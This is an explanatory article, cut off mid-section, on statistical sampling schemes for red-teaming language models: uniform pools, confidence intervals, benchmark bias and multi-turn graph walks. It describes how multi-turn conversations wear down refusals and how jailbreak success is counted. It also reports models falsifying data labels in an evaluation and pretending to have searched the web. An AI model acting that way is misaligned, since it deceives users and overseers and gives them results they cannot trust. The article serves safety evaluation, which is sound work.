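# Sampling schemes for red-teaming language models: uniform, conversational and adaptive sampling, and what each covers

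## What a sampling scheme is and what it has to show

Red-teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find out how it goes wrong. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured search for flaws and vulnerabilities, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. To red-team a language model, a person or a program usually sends it prompts (the messages a user would type), reads the answers, and looks for ones the model should not have given, such as working instructions for a crime.

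No red team can send every prompt, so each follows some rule, even if unwritten, for choosing which ones to send. A sampling scheme makes that rule explicit by giving each prompt, or each whole conversation, a probability of being tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team may find no risks where the risks are high, and that the results vary with the team's make-up, its instructions and the number of rounds of attack. Stating the scheme does not remove these problems, but it lets a reader work out what the team could and could not have found.

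### Why evaluators have to sample

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 Small, an early model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 possible ten-token sequences (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*). Most of these are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to list, and most prompts are longer than ten tokens.

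A much smaller case is easier to reason about. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, took harmful requests from a public benchmark called HarmBench. For each request they had three language models write milder questions around the same subject, and after removing duplicates they kept 100. Suppose that a conversation consists of five different prompts from such a set, which the evaluator sends one after another. There are 100 choices for the first prompt, 99 for the second, and so on:

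100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96 = 9,034,502,400

So 100 prompts make about 9 billion five-prompt conversations. Wang and colleagues give 100^5, or 10 billion, in their introduction, but that figure includes repeated prompts, which their procedures don't allow. The order matters because the model takes the earlier exchange into account when it answers each prompt, and it may answer a question after four innocent ones that it would refuse if asked first. At one conversation per second, the full set would take about 286 years. Wang and colleagues ran 50 conversations for each harmful request under each scheme, or one in every 180 million possible conversations.

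A deployed model receives far more messages than a test set contains. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), and *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. Test sets hold hundreds or thousands of queries, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). At a billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in a billion messages would turn up once a day on average, though about a third of days would pass without one. A test of 1,000 messages, even if they were perfectly typical of what users send, would have a one-in-a-million chance of catching it.

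### The terms

The target model is the language model under test. The pool is the finite set of prompts a scheme draws from, such as the 100 above. A prompt outside the pool is never tried, however often real users send it.

The judge is the person, program or model that decides, under a stated rule, whether an answer is a failure. Wang and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o, as the judge and counted a conversation as a failure if at least one of its answers gave away the harmful information. Angell and colleagues used a judge that scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. For the same model and answers, a threshold of 0.5 would give at least as many failures.

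The failure rate is the probability of a failure under a stated scheme. For conversations it is a sum over everything the scheme can draw:

failure rate = sum over all conversations c of (probability that the scheme draws c) × (probability that the target model fails on c)

The first factor comes from the scheme, and the second comes from the target model and the judge together. "The model's failure rate" is therefore an incomplete description. As Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, changing the method of attack, the scoring rule or the sampling changes the number even when the model stays the same. The judge alone can shift the measured rate considerably. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two systems whose actual failure rate is 50%, and a judge that scores about 80% of each system's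 answers correctly. The judge's errors overstate failures for one system and understate them for the other, so the measured rates average 60% and 46%.

The failure rate equals the share of possible conversations that go wrong only if the scheme draws them all with equal probability. Wang and colleagues don't make this distinction when they interpret a failure rate of at least 0.4 as meaning that at least 40% of the sequences can trigger a catastrophic answer. A scheme could put half its probability on a single conversation that always fails. Its failure rate would then be at least 0.5, even if the other 9 billion conversations were all harmless.

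A trial is one independent run of the scheme. It may be a single prompt, a whole conversation or a whole search campaign, and the choice can greatly affect the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a model to answer what it would normally refuse), in which one scored 0.89 and the other 0.31. The evaluators collected 392 answers per harmful request for the first method and counted a success if any of them was harmful. For the second method, they collected only one answer per request. A request that draws a harmful answer only 1% of the time will do so at least once in 392 tries with probability 0.98, so the gap between the scores may be due more to how successes were counted than to the methods.

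Draws are independent when the result of one trial doesn't affect what the scheme does in the next. In the running example, the conversations are independent of each other, but the five prompts inside one conversation are not, because the scheme cannot reuse a prompt. Fifty rewordings of one prompt that has already worked are closer to one piece of evidence about the failure rate than to the fifty that independent conversations would provide. When a program learns from each attempt before making the next, the attempts are no longer independent. The natural trial is then the whole campaign, and the evaluator would have to run it afresh several times to learn how reliably it succeeds.

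### Two sources of chance

Each trial involves two random draws, first of a prompt by the scheme and then of an answer by the target model. Language models normally pick each token at random from a range of likely ones, so the same prompt can get a refusal in one trial and a harmful answer in another. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a prompt brings out a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A failure rate is the average of these probabilities over the prompts that the scheme draws.

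Two models can have the same average failure rate even if their failures are spread very differently across prompts. Suppose model A always fails on one prompt in the pool of 100 and never on the other 99, while model B fails 1% of the time on every prompt. For single prompts drawn uniformly, both have a failure rate of 1%. An evaluator who sends each of the 100 prompts once is certain to see model A fail and has a 63% chance of seeing model B fail. If the evaluator instead picks one prompt at random and sends it 100 times, the chance of seeing B fail is still 63%, but the chance of seeing A fail drops to 1%.

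Real models show a lot of the second kind of chance. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful queries to five models with safety training. For each query, they first took one answer with the randomness switched off, so the model always chose its most likely next token, and then sampled 10,000 answers with the randomness on.

| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one non-random answer each | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
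|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look identical in the first column but differ by ten points in the second. These failures came from sampling each query repeatedly, without a jailbreak. The second column counts a query as failed even if only one of its 10,000 answers was bad, so it is not a failure rate for ordinary use.

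The average success rate can also stay the same while the success rates of individual prompts change. Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models, 49 times under each of 49 settings. Some of the settings raised the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The average success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with the temperature. More randomness made many prompts less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had almost none, and 49 tries are enough for many of those to succeed at least once.

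Some methods remove chance from the choice of prompt. Yang and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's answers to it go wrong. This isolates the failure rate for that prompt, but the rate may not hold for others. Angell and colleagues found that even rewrites with no hostile intent could shift the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. In a conversation, the effects of prompt choice and of randomness in the model's answers are harder to separate, because each answer becomes part of the model's input before the next prompt. If the scheme also reacts to refusals, the model's random answers help determine which prompts it receives.

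### Estimation and discovery

An evaluator may want to know how often failures occur (estimation) or to find examples of them (discovery). Yang and colleagues note that finding an input that produces a failure does not establish how often that failure occurs, and the running example shows why.

Suppose that a model fails on one in a million of the 9 billion conversations, or about 9,000, and that the evaluator has already found one of these failures. There are 594 conversations that differ from it only in the order of the prompts or in one swapped prompt. Failures tend to resemble each other, so suppose that one in fifty of these neighbours also fails. Testing all 594 would then find about a dozen failures. An evaluator drawing conversations uniformly would need about ten million trials to find ten.

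The search found ten failures in a morning, but it would have found as many in a model that fails on one conversation in ten, so the evaluator cannot tell from the count which of the two models was tested. Kaur's general rule is that a procedure that succeeds nine times in ten against safe and unsafe models alike gives no evidence about which kind was tested.

Estimation has the opposite weakness. Fifty uniform draws from the one-in-a-million model will almost certainly produce no failures, so the evaluator will have no example to show the developers. But the draws do provide some evidence about the failure rate. If it were above 6%, fifty draws would produce no failures less than one time in twenty. A confidence interval is the standard way to express this reasoning. The resulting claim is weak, because 6% is far above one in a million, but the dozen neighbours could not support any claim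 about frequency.

Whether an evaluator needs examples of failures or a failure rate depends on the decision. Developers who want to repair a model need examples, and Chouldechova and colleagues accept that much red-teaming serves as a kind of "existence proof" and isn't intended as measurement. But Wang and colleagues think it possible to find a catastrophic conversation for any language model if the space of conversations is large enough, so an example does little to help rank models. Evaluators need a rate to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

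A rate must meet further conditions before an evaluator can use it to draw conclusions about deployment. Kaur lists three: enough trials to tell a signal from noise, test inputs that represent what users will send, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. More trials help only with the first. An evaluator who ran all 9 billion conversations would know the failure rate for that pool almost exactly, but would still know nothing about how the model responds to a prompt outside the 100 used to build it.

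### The families of scheme

The schemes in use differ in what they do with the information available at each step:

- Uniform sampling gives every prompt or conversation in the pool the same chance.
- Walks through related prompts link prompts that resemble each other and build a conversation by stepping along the links, so that it keeps to a subject.
- Walks that respond to refusals lean towards more harmful prompts after the model answers and towards milder ones after it refuses.
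- Importance sampling draws on purpose from a source in which failures are common, then multiplies each result by a weight that undoes the bias, which makes it possible to estimate rates too low to observe directly.
- Branch-dropping saves effort by abandoning conversations that look unpromising early on, with a correction for those it drops.
- Adaptive search uses the results so far to choose the next attempt and favours failures unlike those it already has, so its users tend to care about coverage, meaning how much of some stated space they have tested.

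Wang and colleagues call their versions of the first three "random node", "graph path" and "adaptive with rejection". In a companion post, also titled *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, they rank the three by the skill of the attacker each one imitates, from one who sends isolated prompts up to one who deliberately steers the conversation.

In the last of these names, "rejection" means that the target model refuses a prompt. The word has a different meaning in statistics, where rejection sampling means drawing candidates and discarding some by a rule so that the rest follow a chosen distribution. Unlike a discarded candidate, a trial in which the model refuses still counts. Suppose that 10 of 50 conversations end in failure and that in another 15 the model refuses all five prompts. The estimated failure rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. An evaluator who treated the refusals as discards would divide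 by 35 and report 29%.

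## Uniform sampling from a pool of prompts

Uniform sampling gives every prompt in the pool an equal chance of being chosen. It needs only a list and a random number generator, and statisticians worked out long ago what an evaluator can conclude from the result. But the conclusion applies only to the pool, so an evaluator first needs to know where the pool came from.

### Building the pool

A public benchmark is the easiest pool to obtain. AdvBench has 520 harmful requests and HarmBench has 400, and teams that test on the same list can compare their results. However, developers have the lists too, and a model can learn to refuse those wordings without learning to refuse the same requests in other words. Some benchmarks also leave out the most sensitive material for practical reasons. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur audits is a Chinese version of SafetyBench with 2,100 multiple-choice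 questions. Its makers removed items with highly sensitive keywords, partly because commercial providers' filters would have blocked them.

Language models can also write the prompts, as many as the evaluator's budget allows. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports safety tests run before the model's release, describes a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that had not helped produce Astra's training data, to check that Astra had not merely learned to resist the attackers used in its training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests of whole conversations in which policy experts specify a simulated user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes that user's messages. Pools like these reflect the habits of the models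 that write them, so an approach that the attacker model does not come up with will be missing however many prompts it writes.

Real conversations come closest to what users send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays them. The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from past ChatGPT traffic, keep each conversation up to that message, and have the new model write the next answer. The pool excludes users who had not let OpenAI use their data, Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Someone planning a crime has more reason than most to use a temporary chat, so these filters may remove some of the conversations that matter most for a safety test.

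Outside evaluators don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use public collections such as WildChat, which was gathered in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their conversations published. Williams and colleagues drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and used them to estimate failure rates in later real use. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic, a fairly small difference given that the WildChat data was years old.

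The results of uniform sampling also depend on the unit drawn. A benchmark lists each prompt once, however many people would send something like it. Williams and colleagues drew messages, which gives a person who sent 100 messages 100 times the weight of a person who sent one. To estimate the share of users who ever see a failure, an evaluator would have to draw users instead.

### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

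OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains results from two pools of prompts. OpenAI built the first, its "challenging prompts", from production conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The second is a uniform sample of past text-only conversations from users who had not opted out. From that sample, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy.

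Williams and colleagues give both kinds of figure for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, next to what happened after its release:

| Kind of failure | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 answers in real use | First rate divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
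| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

The values in the last column vary too much (from 0 to over 1,200) for an evaluator to convert a score on hard prompts into a rate for real use. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the challenging prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, but in real use it failed on such requests about once in every 8,800 answers.

Choosing prompts because a model failed on them also biases comparisons with that model. Suppose models A and B each fail on 50 of the 1,000 prompts in a pool, and only 10 prompts defeat both. An evaluator who builds a hard set from A's 50 failures will find that A fails on all of them and B on 10, even though both models have the same failure rate over the whole pool. OpenAI makes this point about its jailbreak set for GPT-6 Astra. It expected older models to score worse because attackers had written the prompts to defeat those models.

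A uniform sample of traffic avoids this bias, and it predicted changes between models better than the challenging prompts did. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by at least half between one model and the next. Replayed traffic predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Replay was less good at forecasting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for using the browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched the web, which was 21 times as common as forecast. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the test environment and the live product. With a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been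 about 2.5-fold.

### The procedure, and what happens when the whole pool is tested

For single prompts, an evaluator would:

1. Fix the pool, the judge's rule and the number of trials, n, before seeing any answers.
2. Draw n prompts at random, each with the same chance.
3. Send each one in a new conversation, so that earlier answers can't affect later ones.
4. Count the failures, k, and publish k and n together with an interval for the failure rate.

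Each trial requires one answer from the target model and one verdict from the judge. For conversations, the evaluator draws a whole sequence of prompts in step 2, and n is the number of conversations. The standard formulas assume that n is fixed in advance, so they don't apply if the evaluator stops at a convenient moment, such as just after a long clean run.

Most evaluators with a benchmark of a few hundred prompts run all of them, which makes the test a census rather than a sample. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and an evaluator tests 50 prompts chosen at random from a pool of 100 and finds no failures. As many as four of the other 50 could plausibly still fail. If there were five failing prompts in the pool, a random draw of 50 would miss them all only 2.8% of the time. If the evaluator also tested the other 50 and found no failures, they would know that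 none of the 100 fail, and they would not need a confidence interval to account for sampling error.

Real models answer with some randomness, so a clean census doesn't guarantee that the same prompts would pass again. The limits in the next subsection bound the average failure rate over the pool's prompts if the model answered them afresh. This works even if some prompts are riskier than others, because unequal rates make a clean run less likely than equal rates with the same average. The result would extend to prompts outside the benchmark only if its makers had drawn it at random from a larger set. Usually they wrote or selected the prompts, so an interval around a benchmark score can't account for prompts they could have included but didn't.

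### From a count to an interval

The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, contains the failure rates that are compatible with the observed number of failures, k. For a 95% interval, the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower end is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Ten failures in 50 trials give an observed rate of 20% and a 95% interval from 10.0% to 33.7%.

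When there are no failures, the upper limit has a simple formula. If the failure rate is p, a single trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

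The limit is one-sided, so it allows the whole 5% for the possibility that the true rate is higher. A two-sided interval allows 2.5% at each end, and using 0.025 in place of 0.05 raises the limit to about 3.7/n. The one-sided limit is usually the more natural choice when there are no failures, because the lower end is zero anyway, but evaluators should state which one they used.

| Result | Rule of three | Exact one-sided 95% limit | Exact two-sided 95% limit |
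|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 6.0% | 5.8% (1 in 17) | 7.1% (1 in 14) |
| 0 of 520 | 0.58% | 0.57% (1 in 174) | 0.71% (1 in 141) |
| 0 of 2,100 | 0.143% | 0.143% (1 in 701) | 0.176% (1 in 570) |

The first row has the number of conversations Wang and colleagues ran for each harmful request, and the other rows match AdvBench and the SafetyBench subset.

Published results often omit the margin of error where readers most need it. Anthropic prints one beside most of its scores but not beside many scores of 100% or 0%, perhaps because the usual formula gives zero there. In its test of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 handled 60% of conversations appropriately without a system prompt (±14 points) and 94% on Anthropic's consumer site (±7 points). Anthropic gave no margin for the older Fable 5, which scored 100% on the site. If the two printed margins are 95% intervals, each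 corresponds to about 45 independent conversations. A model with a failure rate of 6% could still get a perfect score on 45 conversations.

With far more trials the limit becomes much tighter, but it still applies only to what the judge detects. In testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and had an automated monitor grade any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor gave 34 tasks a grade of 3 or more, a rate of 0.063% with a 95% interval of roughly 0.043% to 0.088%. It gave none a grade of 4, which means behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent draws, the rate of grade-4 flags is below about 1 in 18,100. But outside synthetic tests, every grade-4 flag from this monitor has been a mistake, so its ability to recognise a real case in ordinary work remains unproven, and the true rate of such behaviour could be higher.

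Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more data than bounding the rate of a known one, because the failure has to appear often enough to be noticed. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% total risk of missing any of them. The smallest rate they could rule out was then 2.9 in 100,000, or about 20/n for n conversations, compared with about 3/n for a known failure that never appears in the sample.

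### How much a clean result proves

An upper limit does not show how strongly a clean result should change anyone's mind. Kaur, who works at the research lab of the security company APIsec, approaches this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one the model is risky and fails at some rate, and under the other it is safer and fails at half that rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is safer. After n trials without a failure it is:

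likelihood ratio = [(1 − risky rate) / (1 − safer rate)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio near 1 barely changes them. With 520 prompts and rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, so even odds become about 14 to 1 in favour of the safer model. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, which lowers the probability that the model is risky only from 50% to 44%.

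Clean results lose their force at low rates because almost any model would produce them. This table gives the chance that a model passes every trial, (1 − p)^n:

| True failure rate | 50 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60.5% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
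| 1 in 100,000 | 99.95% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

The table can also be read in reverse to see how many trials it takes to find a failure. For a 95% chance of at least one failure at a failure rate of p, an evaluator needs about 3/p trials: 299 at a rate of 1 in 100, 2,995 at 1 in 1,000 and about 300,000 at 1 in 100,000. Much lower rates require methods that extrapolate beyond the sample or deliberately skew it.

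Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. The likelihood ratios for 520 prompts, again with a safer model that fails half as often, are:

| Risky model's failure rate | Ratio after no failures | Ratio after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.073 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 200 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the risky model's failure rate is 1 in 750. The clean result then divides the odds by 1.41, and the failure multiplies them by 1.41. A single failure is the stronger evidence only below that rate. The rate at which the two are equal is roughly 0.69/n for a benchmark of n prompts, so it falls as the benchmark grows.

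Kaur uses the second half of this finding to defend benchmarks: at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. That is correct, but it is less surprising given that both results favour the safer model, since the ratios in the top two rows of the table are both below 1. A model that fails 1% of the time should produce about five failures in 520 prompts, so finding only one is reassuring. The two results favour different models only when the risky model's failure rate is below about 2.7 in 1,000.

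The last column never reaches 2 because the risky model is, by assumption, only twice as likely as the safer one to fail on any prompt. If the risky model failed on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the safer model failed a tenth as often, instead of half as often, one failure would multiply the odds by 6.3. Whether the model can produce a harmful answer at all is a separate question, which one reproducible example would settle but any number of clean trials would leave open.

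The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a wrong decision would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator should require a ratio of 0.01, which takes 915 clean trials at a rate of 1 in 100 and 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. Comparing two models is harder than vetting one. An evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model, seven times the size of AdvBench, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%.

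Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and the rule for zero failures goes back to a 1983 medical paper. Recomputing the figures confirms them. Two inputs are still open to dispute: the assumed failure rates and the assumption that trials are independent.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Benchmark prompts often come in families, with many paraphrases of one request or many subjects in one template, and each extra member of a family adds less information than a fresh prompt would. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

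design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average family size, and ρ measures how similar results are within families, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (always the same). Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 520 prompts with ρ = 0.1, families of 10 give a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample size of about 274, while families of 25 give a design effect of 3.4 and an effective sample size of about 153. At ρ = 1, the effective sample size equals the number of families, which is about 21 for 520 prompts in families of 25.

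When no prompt produces a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore higher than it would be if the prompts were independent. For 520 prompts in families of 25 with ρ = 0.1, the effective sample size is 153, and the rule of three gives a limit of 2.0% instead of 0.57%. Kaur warns that this is only a rough substitute for modelling the families directly. The standard model for that, the beta-binomial, lets the failure rate vary from family to family and gives a limit of about 1.2% here. So the shortcut overstates the effect of correlation in this case, but the beta-binomial limit is still about twice the limit for independent prompts.

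The same problem affects conversations. Anthropic's new test for influence operations has 16 scenarios with 10 generated conversations each, or 160 in all. If ρ were 0.3, these would be equivalent to about 43 independent conversations. Writing more scenarios would help much more than generating more conversations per scenario, because even an unlimited number of conversations from these 16 scenarios would be equivalent to only about 53 independent ones.

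At the extreme, an evaluator repeats a single task many times. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which the model could falsify data labels, and it did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and the model falsified none. That puts the rate for the second version below about 1 in 6,700, but only for that task and those instructions. The higher rate in the first version shows that a limit measured with one wording can fail to hold for another.

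Sampling several responses to each prompt can also make it unclear whether n counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response worse than a fixed refusal. The 95% interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were bad. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, there could be anywhere from 4 to 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the total. Users would care about this rate because they receive responses. An evaluator can avoid the ambiguity by counting k and n in the same unit.

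### Sampling by category

Families of similar prompts reduce what a sample is worth, but an evaluator can turn known similarities to advantage. Stratified sampling divides the pool into categories, draws at random within each, and combines the results according to each category's share of the pool:

failure rate = sum over categories of (category's share of the pool) × (failure rate within the category)

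The simplest version gives each category trials in proportion to its share of the pool. This ensures that no category is missed by chance, and it removes the sampling error that comes from drawing too many or too few prompts from a risky category. If half the pool fails 30% of the time and the other half 2%, the variance of the estimate falls by about 15%. The gain is close to zero when failures are rare. If a tenth of the pool fails 1% of the time and the rest never fails, the overall rate is 0.1% and the variance falls by only about 1%.

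Oversampling the risky category helps far more. In the same example, 1,000 uniform trials would produce one failure on average. An evaluator who runs 900 trials on the risky tenth and 100 on the rest can expect nine, and the weighted estimate is as precise as one from about 9,000 uniform trials. Without the weighting, nine failures in 1,000 trials would look like a rate of 0.9% rather than 0.1%.

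This gain depends on the evaluator being right about where the risk lies. If nobody knows, oversampling the risky category gives a weaker guarantee than uniform sampling. A hundred trials without a failure in the supposedly safe part are consistent with a failure rate of almost 3% there, and because that part makes up nine tenths of the pool, it alone could bring the overall rate to 2.7%. A uniform sample of 1,000 with one failure would put the 95% upper limit on the overall rate at 0.47%.

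There is little direct evidence on how well such guesses work for harmful answers, but a neighbouring field has tested the idea. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) compared simple random sampling with 12 strategies that use information about each test case, on 17 models that classify computer code. Signs of uncertainty in the model's output helped find errors early, while features of its internal representations were more reliable for estimating accuracy. The results varied widely between tasks and models. The study counted wrong labels, not harmful text, so its rankings may not carry over, but the results suggest that an evaluator should test a stratifying feature on the model at hand before relying on it.

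Categories also help show where a model fails. Anthropic tests single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response to 94.67% of them, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from requests about illegal substances, where Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical detail. The overall score would not have revealed this, and it also depends on how many requests of that kind are in the pool.

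### The gap between the pool and what users send

A confidence interval for the failure rate on the pool cannot by itself limit the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a model passes all 2,100 prompts drawn uniformly from a pool, which gives an upper limit of 0.143% on its failure rate there. If 2% of what users send resembles nothing in the pool, and the model fails on all of it, its failure rate in deployment is at least 2%, about 14 times that limit.

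Kaur tried to measure how much benchmarks differ from ordinary use by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur converted each text into a list of numbers in two ways, one using the words it contains and the other using a neural network that represents meaning, and then scored how similar the lists were. Benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to one another but only about 0.06 to the users' messages.

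This shows a difference, but its size is hard to interpret because ordinary users write about so many things that their messages would score low against almost any narrow collection. On two other measures of distance, Kaur found the benchmarks about as far from each other as from the users' messages. That result is hard to reconcile with Kaur's description of the two benchmarks as partly redundant, and it suggests that the gap between the benchmarks and users' messages is not unusual.

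The comparison also covers only ordinary use. A benchmark of harmful requests should differ from homework questions and recipes, and it could do so while closely resembling what attackers send. Kaur makes no claim about how close that resemblance is, because measuring it requires a large collection of real malicious prompts, and Kaur knows of no public one.

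## Walks through a graph of related prompts

Benchmark prompts also differ from most real messages because no conversation precedes them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request can look ordinary on its own but mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. An evaluator who starts a new conversation for every prompt can't observe a model's failures to recognize such context, however large the pool is, so graph walks draw whole conversations instead.

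### Failures that build over several turns

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured how much the earlier turns matter. They gave each of three open models two harmful requests, in separate conversations, and had a second copy of the same model play a user who kept pursuing the request. A separate safety model, Llama Guard, labelled every answer. In short conversations, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed all 2,048 resulting paths per run. For long conversations, they sampled 2,500 paths for each model and request. Depending on the model and request, 85% to 100% of first answers were labelled safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth answers and 15% to 44% of 51st answers.

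This share kept falling even as the simulated user's messages became safer on average, which suggests that the models were reacting to the earlier conversation, including their own concessions. If each answer depended only on the latest message, the share should have recovered as the messages became milder. The evidence comes from two requests and one judge, and Salmani and Lewis caution that the simulated user may still be pursuing the harmful aim indirectly in messages that Llama Guard labels safe.

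In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which covers medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score also fell, from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns. Single-turn scores only partly predict which models are safest in conversation. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the single-turn and conversational rankings had a correlation of 0.73, but one model rose from sixth on single requests to first in conversations and another dropped from third to eighth.

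The gap between single-turn and multi-turn safety can be small in recent models. In its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 responded safely to all 300 harmful election requests in a single-turn test. It also responded appropriately throughout 98% or 99% of conversations with a persistent simulated user, depending on the setting. These results barely differ, since 300 clean trials could still occur with a failure rate just under 1%. Conversation length alone doesn't seem to cause the decline in safety, since *Useless but Safe?* (2026) found that safety scores stayed stable over several turns when users clarified that their purpose was harmless.

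Wang and colleagues noticed that earlier questions made a harmful answer more likely by distracting the model from refusing, even when the questions weren't directly related. Only related questions had the second effect of giving the model context about what the user wanted.

### Building the graph

Wang and colleagues build a separate graph for each harmful request:

1. To write the pool, each of the three language models names ten people or books connected with the request, such as Alfred Nobel for a request about explosives, and writes five questions around each one.
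2. The researchers pick 20 of these people or books at random, and their questions make up the 100 prompts.
3. As in Kaur's comparison of benchmarks with users' messages, a neural network (an embedding model) turns each prompt into a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and near 0 if the prompts have little in common.
4. The researchers link two prompts with an edge if their similarity is between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower limit keeps linked prompts on related subjects, and the upper limit excludes near-duplicates.

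A conversation is then a walk along the edges. Wang and colleagues describe it as a Markov process, in which the next step's probabilities depend only on the present state. They define the state as a pair (v, S), where v is the current prompt and S is the set of prompts used so far, including v. The state must include S because no conversation may use a prompt twice, so the next step depends on all the earlier prompts.

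### The transition rules

Under the random-node rule, every unused prompt is equally likely to come next:

Pr(next prompt is w, given v and S) = 1 / (number of prompts in the pool but not in S)

This gives each of the 9 billion possible conversations the same probability, so it is uniform sampling.

The graph-path rule restricts the choice to N(v), the set of prompts linked to v:

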